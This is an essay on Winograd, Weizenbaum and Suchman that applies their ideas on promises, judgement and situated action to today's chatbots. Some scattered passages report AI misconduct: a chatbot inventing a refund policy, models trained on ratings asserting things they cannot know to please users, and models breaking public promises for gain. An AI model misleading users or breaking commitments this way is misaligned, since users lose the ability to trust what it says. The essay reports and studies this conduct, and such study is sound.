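Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, took up Lucy Suchman's comparison of the Coordinator with a bookkeeper's ledger. His grandfather had started a small business by paying for things out of his pocket and putting the takings back into it. This worked with an employee or two, but as the business grew, he and the tax authorities needed to know what had come in and for what. Firms also needed a common form of accounting to settle bills with each other. Winograd thought that large organizations needed a shared way of recording promises for the same reason. He denied that speech act theory was a full account of conversation, and compared it to a notation for dance, which doesn't stop anyone from studying dances in other ways.

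He conceded that the approach had worked much better for managing engineering changes in a large manufacturing division than for researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. He also agreed that a system can represent people's work successfully only if they take part in designing it, and that it is dangerous to believe that any representation captures what matters to them.

Winograd's comparison to a ledger is less apt than he thought. A bookkeeper who doubts an entry can count the money in the till, but Ben and Ana have no similar way to check whether "I'll see what I can do" is a promise. That depends on what they both understand Ben to have said, and they may both prefer to leave it vague. The menu pushes him to decide, although he could always choose "Free-form" instead.

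The journal that carried the exchange also published twelve commentaries. In *Speech Acts and Voices*, Suchman (1995) replied to both Winograd and the commentators. One commentator, Lynch, distinguished the claim that the Coordinator reveals a structure that office conversations already have from the claim that it supplies a structure that people can then hold one another to. Winograd made both claims, but his story about his grandfather supports only the second, because what the old man kept in his pocket was not already organized by double-entry bookkeeping.

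Another commentator, Curtis, expected people to judge such software by its performance, not its politics. Suchman replied that somebody has to decide what counts as good performance, and that an organization's members may want different things. Harper complained that Suchman hadn't studied anyone using the program. She defended criticizing what designers write about their products, but she agreed with Orlikowski that categories may help or constrain people, and that only a study of the particular case can show which. By that standard neither side had much evidence, since Suchman relied on the designers' texts and a few field reports, and Winograd on the developers' experience with customers.

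### Whether a chatbot can assert, promise or apologize

Suchman and Winograd both assumed that the commitments in the Coordinator belonged to people. "I promise to do as you request" appeared on Ana's screen only because Ben had chosen to promise. A chatbot can produce the same sentence without anyone having chosen to promise. Some philosophers deny that the sentence then has its ordinary meaning, arguing that no suitable intentions lie behind it. Even if it does have that meaning, it may not commit anyone to anything.

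Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for making assertions. A system's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and those who interact with the system must be able to sanction it. The second requirement reflects their view that assertion is a social practice governed by norms. A model that has been through only the first stage of training fails the first requirement. Further training for correct or well-supported answers may give its outputs a descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn argue that the model still can't be sanctioned. When Air Canada's chatbot described a refund that didn't exist, a misled passenger could complain to the airline or stop flying with it, but she had no obvious way to sanction the chatbot itself.

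Butlin and Viebahn also consider proxy assertions, which a system generates on behalf of a human. This is close to Winograd and Flores's idea that a computer can be a medium for other people's commitments. An airline can state its refund policy through a chatbot, much as it does through a printed notice, although the chatbot's sentence, unlike the notice, was not approved by anyone at the airline.

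Winograd had imagined a similar arrangement in a hospital, in which a pharmacist sets up a machine to fill routine prescriptions. The pharmacist's one declaration in advance replaces a separate response to each request. Winograd wanted designers to ask whom a nurse could talk to when her request didn't fit the standard form. The pharmacist at least knows which requests the machine will accept. An airline with a chatbot still takes on commitments, but it can't foresee their content, so it has reason to be careful.

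*The Polite Liar* (2025) treats a model's outputs as its own assertions. In its example, a model without access to a calendar tells a user, "The meeting is at 3 PM." On this account, the model violates a norm of assertion by presenting itself as in a position to know, and training on human ratings encourages this because it rewards giving people the answers they want. If Butlin and Viebahn are right, whoever built or deployed the model has violated the norm, while the model, like a stopped clock, is wrong without violating any norm. The complaint about training holds on either view because the user is misled in both cases.

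In a lecture, Schlangen (2025) argued that assertion requires personhood, that language models aren't persons, and that they therefore produce only "loose talk". He also presented the reverse argument, that if assertion requires personhood and language models do assert, they must be persons. Both arguments are valid and share their first premise, so accepting that premise doesn't settle which conclusion is right. Anyone who finds it obvious both that chatbots make assertions and that they aren't persons should doubt the premise.

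Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, think there are strong reasons both for and against saying that chatbots make assertions. They propose an intermediate category of "proto-assertors", which do something like asserting without fully doing it. According to *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025), others deny that language models can perform speech acts at all, though one of them, Reto Gubelmann, adds "for now". The intermediate category is attractive, but it needs an account of what a user may demand from a proto-assertor if it is to do more than name the disagreement.

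*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider promises, apologies and declarations inappropriate from systems without a body or a psychology, but accept that statements and some requests can serve users' purposes. Treating promises more strictly than statements makes practical sense because a reader can often check a statement without trusting its source, while a promise is only as reliable as the promiser's ability and willingness to keep it.

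*Empty Commitments* (2026) is about whether language-model agents are able to do what they promise. In speech act theory, a promise is defective if the speaker can't perform the promised act, and what an agent can do depends on how its developers have deployed it. A chatbot that can't send anything after the conversation ends may still print "I'll remind you tomorrow." Engineers can fix this by adding a timer or preventing the chatbot from printing the sentence. Willingness may be a bigger problem, since *Empty Commitments* also cites work in which models broke public promises for gain.

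A person who makes a promise must also know who can release her from it. In the example of the sales figures, only Ana can release Ben, so the Coordinator put the option to withdraw a request on her menu but not on his. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested whether language-model agents follow the same rule in simulated workplace chats. Smaller models kept promises even after the person entitled to release them had done so. Larger models, and models that reason before answering, dropped a promise when anyone directly told them to. Nearly all of them took the promise up again when a bystander asked. When the researchers stated the rule, the models stopped deferring to the wrong people, and an agent that kept its own ledger of promises could then apply the rule unaided. The chats were scripted and most runs used a single sample, so agents in real offices may make different mistakes.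 Still, it is striking that models so skilled at conversation benefited from the kind of explicit rule that the Coordinator had in the 1980s.

Although an apology expresses a state of mind, a railway company can apologize for a late train even if nobody in its offices feels sorry. Passengers may accept the apology if the company refunds their fares. Similarly, when the company's chatbot prints "I'm sorry for the inconvenience", the sentence can be part of a real apology if the company stands behind it, even if the chatbot has no feelings. Otherwise the sentence resembles ELIZA's remark that it was sorry to hear the user was depressed.

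### Whether understanding requires being answerable

Butlin and Viebahn use sanctions to explain what assertion is. Winograd and Flores need the stronger claim that answerability is part of understanding, but some ordinary cases count against that claim.

A three-year-old who hears "There's a biscuit in the blue tin" and goes straight to the blue tin has understood the sentence. But if she promises to be good all day tomorrow, no sensible adult will hold her to it. A defender of the premise can reply that her parents already correct her, look disappointed when she fibs, and hold her to a little more each year. That is probably how she learns what a promise is. But she can understand a sentence about a tin well before she is answerable for much. And if correction were enough, it would be hard to exclude language models, which developers correct on a very large scale.

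Suppose a dying woman tells her nephew that the key to her desk is under a flowerpot. If she is lying, he will find out after the funeral, when nobody can sanction her. She has still made an assertion, and she plainly understands it. Butlin and Viebahn might answer that she is the kind of being people can sanction, even if by then it is too late. Winograd and Flores might say that she is responsible for what she said, since her nephew could rightly blame her for lying even though he couldn't punish her.

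Winograd and Flores's answer seems right about the woman, but it raises a problem for the premise, because it doesn't explain why she is responsible for her words and a language model isn't. The natural explanation is that she knew what she was saying and what it would mean to her nephew. But if she is responsible because she understands, Winograd and Flores can't also say that she understands because she is responsible. They would need another explanation, perhaps that she belongs to a community whose members treat one another as responsible. Then a computer's exclusion would depend partly on how people choose to treat it, and "never" would be too strong.

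Answerability isn't enough for understanding either. A contract can bind a company even if none of the company's current staff can read the language it is written in.

A more modest premise is that understanding a language includes knowing what people commit themselves to when they speak. The case of a listener makes this plausible. A train passenger who overhears a couple arguing about which of them promised to collect the children can follow the quarrel without taking on any commitment or saying a word. But she has to know that "I'll collect them" was more than a prediction, and that the man who said it now owes the woman an explanation. A language model can be good or bad at recognizing such commitments, and tests like the one on releasing promises can measure this. The modest premise therefore gives no reason to think that computers in general can't understand.

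## Weizenbaum on judgement and calculation

Weizenbaum's main objection to artificial intelligence would still apply even if a computer could understand a promise and keep it. He asked which decisions people ought to make themselves, a question the reception of ELIZA led him to.

### Confiding in a program

ELIZA imitated a therapist using a script called DOCTOR. Floyd (2023), in *From Joseph Weizenbaum to ChatGPT*, lists three reactions to it that shocked her friend Weizenbaum. Users told the program their secrets and treated it as a person. Practising psychotherapists thought an improved version could automate their work. Many people believed the program could be extended into a general method for understanding language.

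Weizenbaum had expected the program to lose its magic once people knew how it worked. But his secretary knew that it didn't understand what she typed, and when he walked in on her using it, she still reacted as if he had interrupted a private conversation. Explaining a program can correct people's beliefs about it without changing how it feels to talk to. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* describes a recent parallel. Days after ChatGPT gained a voice mode, OpenAI's head of safety posted that she had just had "a quite emotional, personal conversation" with it.

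The psychotherapists worried Weizenbaum more. In 1966 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and two colleagues suggested that a computer system could treat several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum asked how a psychiatrist must see his patients if he thinks of himself as an information processor following rules. But Colby was responding to a shortage of therapists in mental hospitals, and a patient with no therapist might not care how psychiatrists see themselves, so Weizenbaum needed an argument against computer therapy that would still apply if the treatment worked.

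### Deciding and choosing

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), subtitled *From Judgment to Calculation*, Weizenbaum distinguished deciding from choosing. A program can decide, because deciding means following a procedure to its result. Choosing depends on a person's values and on the life that formed them.

Suppose a judge must settle where a child will live after her parents separate. A program gives each home points out of ten for two things, keeping the child at her present school ($x_1$) and the time a parent can spend with her ($x_2$), and computes

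$$S = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

A program comparing two homes in a custody case might give the father's home scores of 10 and 4 and the mother's 3 and 9, with the second score measuring time. If both scores have a weight of 1, the father wins by 14 to 12. If time counts double, the mother wins by 21 to 18. Working out the totals is what Weizenbaum calls deciding, but someone also has to choose the weights and whether to leave out the child's own wishes. A programmer could write a rule for setting the weights, but then somebody would have to choose that rule.

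Weizenbaum illustrated the difference between deciding and choosing with SHRDLU's series of answers to Winograd, which ended with "BECAUSE YOU ASKED ME TO." He wrote that the explanation of a human act can end with "Because I chose to." He added that many people spend their working days in SHRDLU's position. A benefits clerk who applies a table to each applicant makes decisions all day, but she makes a choice if she refuses to apply it to a dying man. *The Limits of Computation* traces part of this idea to Hannah Arendt, who complained that policymakers "did not judge; they calculated".

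A determinist will object that the chain of reasons doesn't end with the choice, since the judge's upbringing explains her values. Weizenbaum could accept this, because he allowed that every human act might involve a chain of calculations. When the judge says that she chose, she accepts that the parents may blame her, and she can't escape the blame by pointing to her upbringing. On this reading, choosing is close to what Winograd and Flores called commitment, and it has the same problem, which is to explain why a person can be answerable and a program can't.

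### Whether a computer's intelligence must be alien

McCarthy asked, "What do judges know that we cannot tell a computer?" and answered "nothing". Weizenbaum disagreed, though in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976) he repeated a sentence from his book saying that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could attain in principle. He argued that a computer acquires its knowledge through a different history from a human being's, so its intelligence must always be alien "with respect to a certain range of human affairs." Greenberger's *Book-review complaint* (1977) quotes the book's explanation that an organism is largely defined by the problems it faces, and that people face problems no machine could be made to face.

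Weizenbaum supported this with a 1923 US Supreme Court decision in a case from Puerto Rico. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that the court should defer to local judges, because someone brought up within a legal system reads it in light of "a thousand influences gained only from life." A computer presumably lacks far more of these influences than an able judge from Washington does.

Holmes's remark shows that outsiders start at a disadvantage, but not that they can never catch up. A lawyer who moved to San Juan and practised there for twenty years might learn most of what the local judges know.

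In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) offered the counterexample of people who are both deaf and blind, who develop views of the world surprisingly similar to other people's despite very different experience. This is a good reply to the claim that any large difference in experience rules out understanding. It works less well against Weizenbaum, because a deaf and blind child still gets hungry, depends on her parents and fears losing them, and so faces most of the problems he had in mind. But Weizenbaum then needs to explain which problems matter for which tasks. For example, few people would disqualify a childless judge from custody cases because she has never feared losing custody of a child.

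Language models also change the meaning of McCarthy's question. In 1976 a computer could use only what somebody had managed to tell it. Nobody told a language model what a custody dispute is like, but its training text probably contains many accounts by people who have been through one. Weizenbaum therefore can't infer that a machine lacks a piece of human knowledge just because no programmer could have stated it, though these accounts don't give the model a human history.

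### Tasks that people should not hand over

Weizenbaum's second claim was that people ought not to give computers certain tasks, regardless of what computers can do. *The Limits of Computation* quotes him as saying that computers can make judicial and psychiatric decisions, and may even get some right, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept."

That sentence seems to rest on the first claim, since the obvious reason for rejecting the basis of a computer's decision is that it's alien. Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, read the whole book this way. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, summarized its argument in roughly these steps:

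1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore the parts of human experience that no language can describe.
3. Therefore, it is wrong to have computers do tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

If this were the whole argument, a computer that understood people could do any job, and the second claim would fail if premise 2 were false.

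But the reason Weizenbaum gave McCarthy for opposing computer psychotherapy doesn't depend on premise 2. He wrote that a surgeon has to keep a psychological distance from the patient while cutting, and that many surgeons end up seeing everyone, including themselves, as objects. He feared that patients of a computer therapist would come to see themselves the same way. His objection would still apply to a program that understood its patients perfectly, if treatment by a machine led them to think of themselves as mechanisms in need of adjustment.

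A defendant might insist on being tried by fellow citizens even if a statistician could tell the guilty from the innocent more reliably than twelve jurors can. That objection would have nothing to do with how well the statistician understands people. Nor does a lack of understanding always disqualify a helper. A guide dog's intelligence is alien to its owner's reasons for going to the bank, but that is no reason to take the dog away.

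Premise 1 also has difficulties. Buchanan pointed out that people sometimes want to be treated anonymously, as when they vote. A student whose examiner dislikes her may likewise want her name left off the script. Whether it is wrong to treat someone as less than a whole person seems to depend on what she is entitled to in that situation.

Weizenbaum and McCarthy also argued about whether machine therapy could count as a cure. Weizenbaum compared it to prefrontal lobotomy, which "cures" certain disorders but does terrible harm. McCarthy answered that an operation that destroys essential parts of the personality isn't a cure. Their positions were closer than they noticed, because McCarthy wanted any psychiatric program to face the usual medical tests for efficacy and side effects, and a damaged self-image would be a side effect. But Weizenbaum also expected such programs to harm people who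 never used them, by changing their idea of what it means to be human. A clinical trial would not measure that harm, and he gave little evidence for it.

### The quarrel of 1976

McCarthy's review, *An Unreasonable Book*, called the book moralistic and incoherent. He was most alarmed that Weizenbaum described some lines of research, such as connecting an animal's brain to a computer, as "obscene", and rejected them without first weighing their dangers and benefits. McCarthy thought such a vague word invited abuse by whoever had the power to apply it. In his reply he asked for a definition, so that graduate students in artificial intelligence could know which research counted as obscene.

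Buchanan had the same worry, though he found the book worth discussing. Some biologists had called for a halt to certain recombinant DNA experiments, and Weizenbaum had asked why they felt they had to give a reason. Buchanan replied that if scientists don't explain why research should stop or continue, neither the public nor its representatives can make an informed decision. Weizenbaum wanted researchers to listen to an inner voice, but Buchanan observed that we don't know what another person's conscience tells him, so his consulting it doesn't necessarily make us safer.

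The critics were right on this point. Someone who wants to keep computers out of the consulting room is asking other people to give something up, and those people can fairly ask why. Weizenbaum gave a reason when McCarthy pressed him, and that reason strengthens his position.

Much of the rest was about politics and tone. In his draft review, McCarthy said the book owed much to the new left. Weizenbaum compared this to calling an opponent a "pinko", and McCarthy conceded that the sentence might have to go. McCarthy withdrew a statement that science is the main source of knowledge after Weizenbaum asked how he knew who his father was. He then challenged Weizenbaum to a public debate at MIT. Greenberger, a physicist, complained that having McCarthy review a book attacking his own field was like "letting the wolf tend the sheep."

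### Programs that nobody understands

Chapter 9 of Weizenbaum's book is about large programs that many people have patched over many years. The original programmers have left, nobody knows why certain parts are there, and the people who rely on the results are afraid to change anything. Weizenbaum had already complained in 1972 that no human is responsible for "what the machine says" in such cases, and Winograd later made the same complaint about expert systems.

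*The Limits of Computation* quotes Weizenbaum's view that even huge systems can be comprehensible if they are models of "very robust theories." A program that calculates a spacecraft's path may be enormous, but an engineer who knows mechanics can tell roughly what it should do and recognize when it has gone wrong. Banks have no comparable theory for predicting who will repay a loan.

Language models only partly fit Weizenbaum's description. There is a precise mathematical account of how training adjusts their weights, but it isn't a theory of loans or custody disputes. Floyd observes that specialists could explain ELIZA's workings satisfactorily, while even experienced observers can't predict what a modern chatbot will print. The lost programmers in Weizenbaum's example had once understood their own parts of the program. Nobody ever understood a trained model's weights in that way, so there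 is no earlier understanding to recover.

Buchanan suggested that a competent manager using such a program understands the basis of its decisions and remains able and willing to override them. Buchanan also suggested that a program is less dangerous if it can show its reasoning. A language model will readily give reasons for an answer, but these are also generated text and, unlike SHRDLU's record of its goals, may not describe what led to the answer. A manager who accepts them because they sound sensible has not met Buchanan's standard.

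### The geriatric robot

In 1983 Weizenbaum reviewed *The Fifth Generation*, by the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck, for The New York Review of Books. They described a Japanese plan to build machines that could reason and make judgements. Weizenbaum thought the plan's prospects were very dim if "judgment" kept its usual meaning.

Weizenbaum was more disturbed by a robot that they imagined for old people. It would bathe its owner, take her out into the sun and ask to hear her favourite stories again, and they wrote that "it means it." They acknowledged that human caretakers ought to do all this, but said that humans grow bored and greedy. Weizenbaum replied that someone would have programmed the robot to lie systematically to its owner about enjoying her stories.

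In the exchange that followed, Feigenbaum and McCorduck told Weizenbaum that the robot was an obvious send-up and offered to build him an expert system for recognizing jokes. They also defended computers by comparing them to reading and writing, without which much of the world's wickedness would be impossible. Weizenbaum was not amused, and replied that people could and would build such a robot and that it fitted naturally into the world the rest of their book recommended.

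His charge of lying depends on whether the robot really enjoyed the stories, because if it did, it would be telling the truth. But either way, the owner's children might visit less often because the robot was there. Weizenbaum responded similarly to the book's claim that many patients would rather answer a computer's questions than a doctor's, wanting to know first what was wrong with the doctors.

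### Whether learned systems calculate

A language model's program consists of arithmetic, so in one sense the model only calculates. This does little to settle whether it can judge, because Weizenbaum himself allowed that human acts might involve chains of calculation, and one could also describe the neurons in a judge's brain without mentioning values.

In the custody example, calculating meant applying criteria and weights that someone had chosen. A language model doesn't do this unless a user gives it a formula. If it tends to favour the father in this case, the tendency comes from what people wrote about other families and from raters' preferences among answers. None of these people was making a decision about this child. Weizenbaum's contrast leaves out this possibility because it covers only a person weighing up the case and a program applying criteria that a person laid down.

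The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith drew a similar contrast when writing about deep learning. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he used "reckoning" for what computers do, including those that learn, and "judgment" for deliberation grounded in ethical commitment and suited to the situation. He thought learned systems had improved on the older programs in an important way. SHRDLU's world came already divided into blocks and pyramids, whereas a network trained on photographs can respond to countless details that nobody has sorted into objects. But in Smith's view such a network still doesn't distinguish between its representation of a thing and the thing itself, and has no stake in getting it right. He cited the philosopher John Haugeland's complaint that computers "don't give a damn."

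Suppose a report describes the father as "unreliable", and the judge learns that he missed three meetings because he was in hospital. She should stop using the word and look at the case again, because she is trying to find out about the father and the report is only a means to that end. A language model that receives the hospital letter may also revise its answer, but Smith would say that it has only processed another piece of text. His contrast is hard to test on any single case, because good reckoning may produce the same words as judgement. Any difference should appear over many cases in which the wording does not match the substance.

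### Comparing how models and people evaluate

*The Simulation of Judgment in LLMs*, by Edoardo Loru and colleagues (2025), compares how language models and people assess news sites. The study tested six models against the ratings of two organizations that employ experts to assess news outlets, and against people without special training. In one part of the study, the models and the people followed the same procedure of selecting criteria, retrieving content from a site and writing a justification for their rating. The models' ratings largely agreed with the experts', but the models relied on different criteria from the human participants. Loru and colleagues suggest that the models relied partly on associations between words where people would consider the context. They also found political asymmetries in the models' ratings.

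This is evidence that people and models can agree on an answer but reach it differently. But the criteria that people and models report aren't a direct record of how they reached their ratings. The comparison also can't show that the human method was better, since the experts' ratings were the standard and the models' ratings agreed well with them.

A more direct test is to change a question's wording while keeping its substance. In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to models and a representative sample of 285 Americans. When a moral rule conflicted with the better overall outcome, the models showed a stronger preference for inaction than the people did. In a second study, with 474 participants, most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded.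 A model could therefore advise against an action when asked whether to take it, but recommend the same action when asked whether to refrain. The human participants didn't show this bias. The researchers compared versions of models and traced both tendencies to the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

The second result fits Smith's description well, because the answer depended on the form of the question when it should have depended on the situation. But this bias isn't a permanent feature of learned systems. If later training produced it, different training might remove it, and newer models may already behave differently.

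In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment on 31 US federal judges. The case was an appeal by a defendant convicted of war crimes. The experiment varied whether precedent supported the conviction and how sympathetic the defendant was, which had no legal relevance. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was, whereas the judges had been swayed by sympathy and not by precedent. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, who ran the original experiment, reported that the judges discussed precedent and policy in their written reasons and didn't mention the defendant's characteristics.

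This should be awkward for anyone who thinks judgement is always better than calculation. The model did better than the judges by the law's own standard, and the judges' explanations did not show what had influenced them. Weizenbaum could reply that sympathy has a place in justice, but then a judge should be able to admit it in her reasons so that the other side can answer.

### A custody decision

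The case of the separating parents shows what each of Weizenbaum's claims requires. Suppose the mother is moving to another town, the father is staying near the school, and a court asks a language model to read the file and decide where the child should live.

The first claim is that the model will miss something. According to the file, the girl told a social worker that she "doesn't mind" where she lives. A judge may suspect that she does mind and is trying not to hurt either parent. A language model may well produce the same interpretation, since people have often written about children in her position. To check how far the model's answer depends on the family's circumstances, the court could ask it in one run whether the girl should move and in another whether she should stay. If it answers no both times, it isn't fit to decide the case. The court could also swap the words "mother" and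 "father", or have someone rewrite the social worker's report in plainer language, and see whether the recommendation changes. Failing such tests would give the first claim some support, while passing them across many families would weaken it for this kind of decision.

Suppose the model passes, and children do at least as well after its decisions as after the judges'. Somebody still has to decide what "doing well" means. Good marks at school and a close relationship with both parents both matter, and a court that measures only marks has made an unstated choice about what counts in a family. The parent who loses also has a claim to hear the reasons from someone who could have decided otherwise and who will have to defend the decision on appeal. Both points support the second claim even if the model has no defects.

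Weizenbaum's reasons aren't conclusive either. If the court is so short of judges that the girl must wait a year, her parents might prefer a good decision now from a machine to a human one later. If the judges in that court were also known to favour the better-dressed parent, the case for the machine would be stronger. Weizenbaum wrote as though machines should never do certain tasks, but his reasons seem to support a weaker claim, that a court should need a very good reason to take such a decision away from people.

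A court might compromise by treating the model's output as advice and leaving the decision to the judge, so that someone is formally answerable. But a judge with forty files to read before Friday may sign whatever the model recommends. The parents would then be in the situation Weizenbaum described in his ninth chapter, even though a judge had signed the decision. The court could watch for this by having the judge write down her own view before she sees the model's recommendation, and by counting how often she changes it afterward.

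## Suchman on plans and situated action

Suchman studied people using a photocopier, whereas Weizenbaum mostly wrote about courts, hospitals and other places where a bad decision can do serious harm. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), a doctoral thesis that Xerox published and that became the basis of her 1987 book, examined how people interacted with a program that gave them instructions for making copies. She used "understanding" mainly to mean a kind of competent use involving two parties, in which each can follow what the other is doing and they can notice and correct a misunderstanding, a process that students of conversation call repair.

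### Two navigators

Suchman begins with two navigators whom the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin compared in 1964. The European charts a course before he leaves and tries to stay on it. If something unexpected happens, he changes the plan before acting. The navigator from Truk, a group of islands in the Pacific, sets off with only a destination. He steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of the water on the side of the boat. He can point to the island at any moment, but he can't describe his course.

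The European navigator can explain his actions by showing his chart, so scientists have tended to take him as the model of intelligent action. But the chart doesn't show the gust that pushes the bow round, which somebody has to feel and correct for. Suchman concluded that action, "however planned or unplanned", is essentially like the Trukese navigator's. She accepted that people make plans and that plans are useful, but denied that a plan determines what a person does from one moment to the next.

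Gladwin's contrast between the European and Trukese navigators is less sharp than it looks. He wrote that the Trukese navigator does no planning, "unless the intention to proceed to a particular island can be considered a plan". If that intention counts, the two navigators differ only in how much they decide beforehand. Suchman's argument still holds, because it requires only that both leave a great deal undecided.

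### The plan in the head

Suchman opposed the view that a plan comes before an action and produces it. The psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram wrote in 1960 that a plan is to an organism essentially what a program is to a computer.

Shakey, a robot that the Stanford Research Institute began building in the mid-1960s, worked on this principle. It had to find its way through several rooms and move objects between them. Its planning program, STRIPS, worked backward from the goal. To get a box into the next room, for example, the robot must push it through the door, and to push it, the robot must first be beside it. STRIPS continued in this way until it reached a situation the robot was already in.

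SHRDLU's stack of goals was a similar sort of plan, but nothing in SHRDLU's world moved unless the program moved it. Shakey was on a real floor, where things could go wrong, so a second program, PLANEX, monitored the plan as the robot carried it out. Suchman points out that PLANEX didn't monitor the robot's actual movements. It treated each step as successful and added a little to its estimate of the error in the robot's position. When the estimate grew large enough, a camera checked where Shakey was.

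On the same view, people understand each other by working out the plan behind what someone does. The planning researcher James Allen gave the example of turning on a light. This usually means flipping a switch, but it may mean tightening the bulb in a basement or hitting the wall in an old house. These movements have little in common except their purpose, so an observer has to recognize the purpose.

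Suchman agreed that people do this, but she thought the theory didn't explain how. She borrowed an exchange from the linguist John Gumperz in which one secretary asks another whether she will be there for ten minutes. The other tells her to take her break, although nobody has mentioned a break. A programmer could add a rule that this question is a request to leave the office if it is asked around break time. But if a courier is due, the same question at the same hour may be a request to sign for a parcel.

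Another difficulty is that some intentional actions don't seem to have a plan behind them. When a child runs into the road, a driver brakes on purpose, but she hasn't planned to. A defender of the theory can say that she had a plan without being aware of it. Suchman objected that one could then attribute a plan to any involuntary response, and the theory would no longer distinguish deliberate actions from reflexes.

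### Plans as maps

Suchman compared a plan to a map. A mapmaker leaves out most of what is on the ground because the traveller will be able to see it. If a walker's map shows a path beside a church, she can find the path and step around a puddle that the map doesn't show. Adding the puddle would not improve the map, since the puddle may be gone tomorrow.

Suchman thought vagueness suited ordinary plans, because nobody can foresee the circumstances in which they will be used. Planning researchers treated it as a fault and tried to correct it by adding detail. Suchman used the term "situated action" for action that people work out in response to the circumstances they meet. Following a plan is situated action even when the plan succeeds, because the person has to work out what it requires in those circumstances.

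Instructions also leave out how an action is carried out. Suchman discussed an example that Searle had taken from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from his wife's list while a detective writes down everything he takes. At the end the two lists are identical. Searle was interested in what counts as a mistake in each list, but Suchman noticed that neither describes how the man shopped, such as which aisle he tried first or how he chose between two brands of butter.

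An account given afterward also leaves things out. In Ronald Amerine and Jack Bilmes's study of science lessons, a class of eight- or nine-year-olds tried an experiment with two equivalent pans of water. After one child failed with the first pan and another succeeded with the second, the children decided that the second pan was luckier, and most wanted to use it. A report of the experiment would rightly leave out the choice of pan. But the children couldn't have learned from the instructions alone that it made no difference, because instructions always leave the person following them to work out some of what matters.

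Applied to machines, the argument has roughly these steps:

1. A plan describes an action only in outline.
2. What someone should do at a particular moment depends on circumstances that the outline leaves out.
3. People deal with this by attending to the situation and by repairing misunderstandings as they arise.
4. A machine that relies on a plan written in advance has very little access to the situation.
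5. Therefore, such a machine can't reliably follow what its user is doing.

Premises 1 and 2 resemble what Winograd and Flores said about background, but premise 4 is about access to the current situation. It would be true even of a machine with an excellent stock of knowledge if that machine couldn't tell what was going on in front of it.

### Making sense of random advice

Suchman took much of her account of understanding from Harold Garfinkel, the founder of ethnomethodology, a branch of sociology that studies how people make sense of everyday life. In one exercise, Garfinkel asked his students to write down a short conversation on the left side of a page and, on the right, what the speakers had understood each other to be talking about. He kept asking for more accuracy and clarity until the students complained that the task was impossible. Suchman agreed, because each explanation they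 wrote gave them something else to explain. The speakers didn't already have a list of assumptions in mind that the students could simply copy out.

In another of his experiments, students described personal problems to someone they believed was a counsellor in another room. They could ask only yes-or-no questions, and the "counsellor" chose the answers at random. The students nevertheless found advice in the answers. One asked whether he should come to school every night after supper to study. The answer was no, and he reported that the counsellor had said he shouldn't come to school and study.

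When two answers seemed to conflict, students supposed that the counsellor had learned more about the problem and changed his mind, or that he had some deeper purpose. They also reinterpreted earlier answers to fit the latest one. Garfinkel called this the documentary method of interpretation, in which people treat what someone says as evidence of an intention and then use that supposed intention to interpret the words.

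Suchman inferred that ELIZA's conversations made sense largely because its users read sense into its replies. The experiment supports Weizenbaum's own explanation of his program and goes further, because ELIZA reused the user's words, whereas the random answers had no connection with the questions. If students could find several minutes of coherent advice in random answers, a user's impression that a machine understands her is very weak evidence that it does.

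However, people use the same method on each other. A woman who texts her brother a long account of her day and gets back "ok" will probably decide that he is busy, and she may well be right. So even when a user contributes much of the sense in a conversation, the other party may still contribute some. The test is what happens when the interpretation is wrong. If the woman has misread the "ok", her brother can explain that he was agreeing to pick her up on Friday. Weizenbaum had admitted that ELIZA worked by concealing its lack of understanding, and he thought a more useful successor would have to reveal its misunderstandings so that the user could correct them.

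### The study of the photocopier

Suchman became interested in the photocopier because of complaints that it was "too complicated". She spent about 20 hours watching new users in ordinary offices and saw that they were confused, but couldn't work out why because she was confused too. For the main study, she made video recordings that she could watch repeatedly.

By then the copier had an attached computer and display, with what its makers called an "expert help system". Richard Fikes, who had earlier helped create STRIPS, designed the system. It prompted users to describe their originals and the copies they wanted, chose a plan for the job, and displayed instructions a few at a time. It treated anyone following the instructions as carrying out the plan.

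To choose the next display, the program started at the last step of the plan and checked whether the copier was ready for it. Printing required a closed cover, for example, so if the cover was open, the program went back to the step for closing it and displayed those instructions. This avoided telling users to do things they had already done. But the program could detect only a few changes, such as a cover closing, paper arriving in a tray, or a user making a choice on the display.

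Suchman filmed people who had never used the system, since it was intended to need no introduction. She gave them tasks that she had seen cause trouble in offices and then left them alone. Many worked in pairs and had to agree on what to do, so they told each other what they thought was happening, and she could hear it too.

Suchman transcribed the recordings in four columns. The first held the users' actions that the machine couldn't detect, including everything they said, and the second held the actions it could detect. The third held the machine's actions that users could see. The fourth held the design rationale, which was the designer's reason for making the machine respond as it did.

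#### A success

One pair wanted two-sided copies from a bound journal. The copier could make these only from loose pages, so they first had to copy the journal page by page on the glass, under a heavy hinged part called the Bound Document Aid. The instructions on the display were to pull a latch and lift up and to the left. One of them struggled with the latch until she looked at the picture and realized that the whole top of the machine was supposed to lift. They put the journal on the glass, closed a smaller cover over it and pressed Start.

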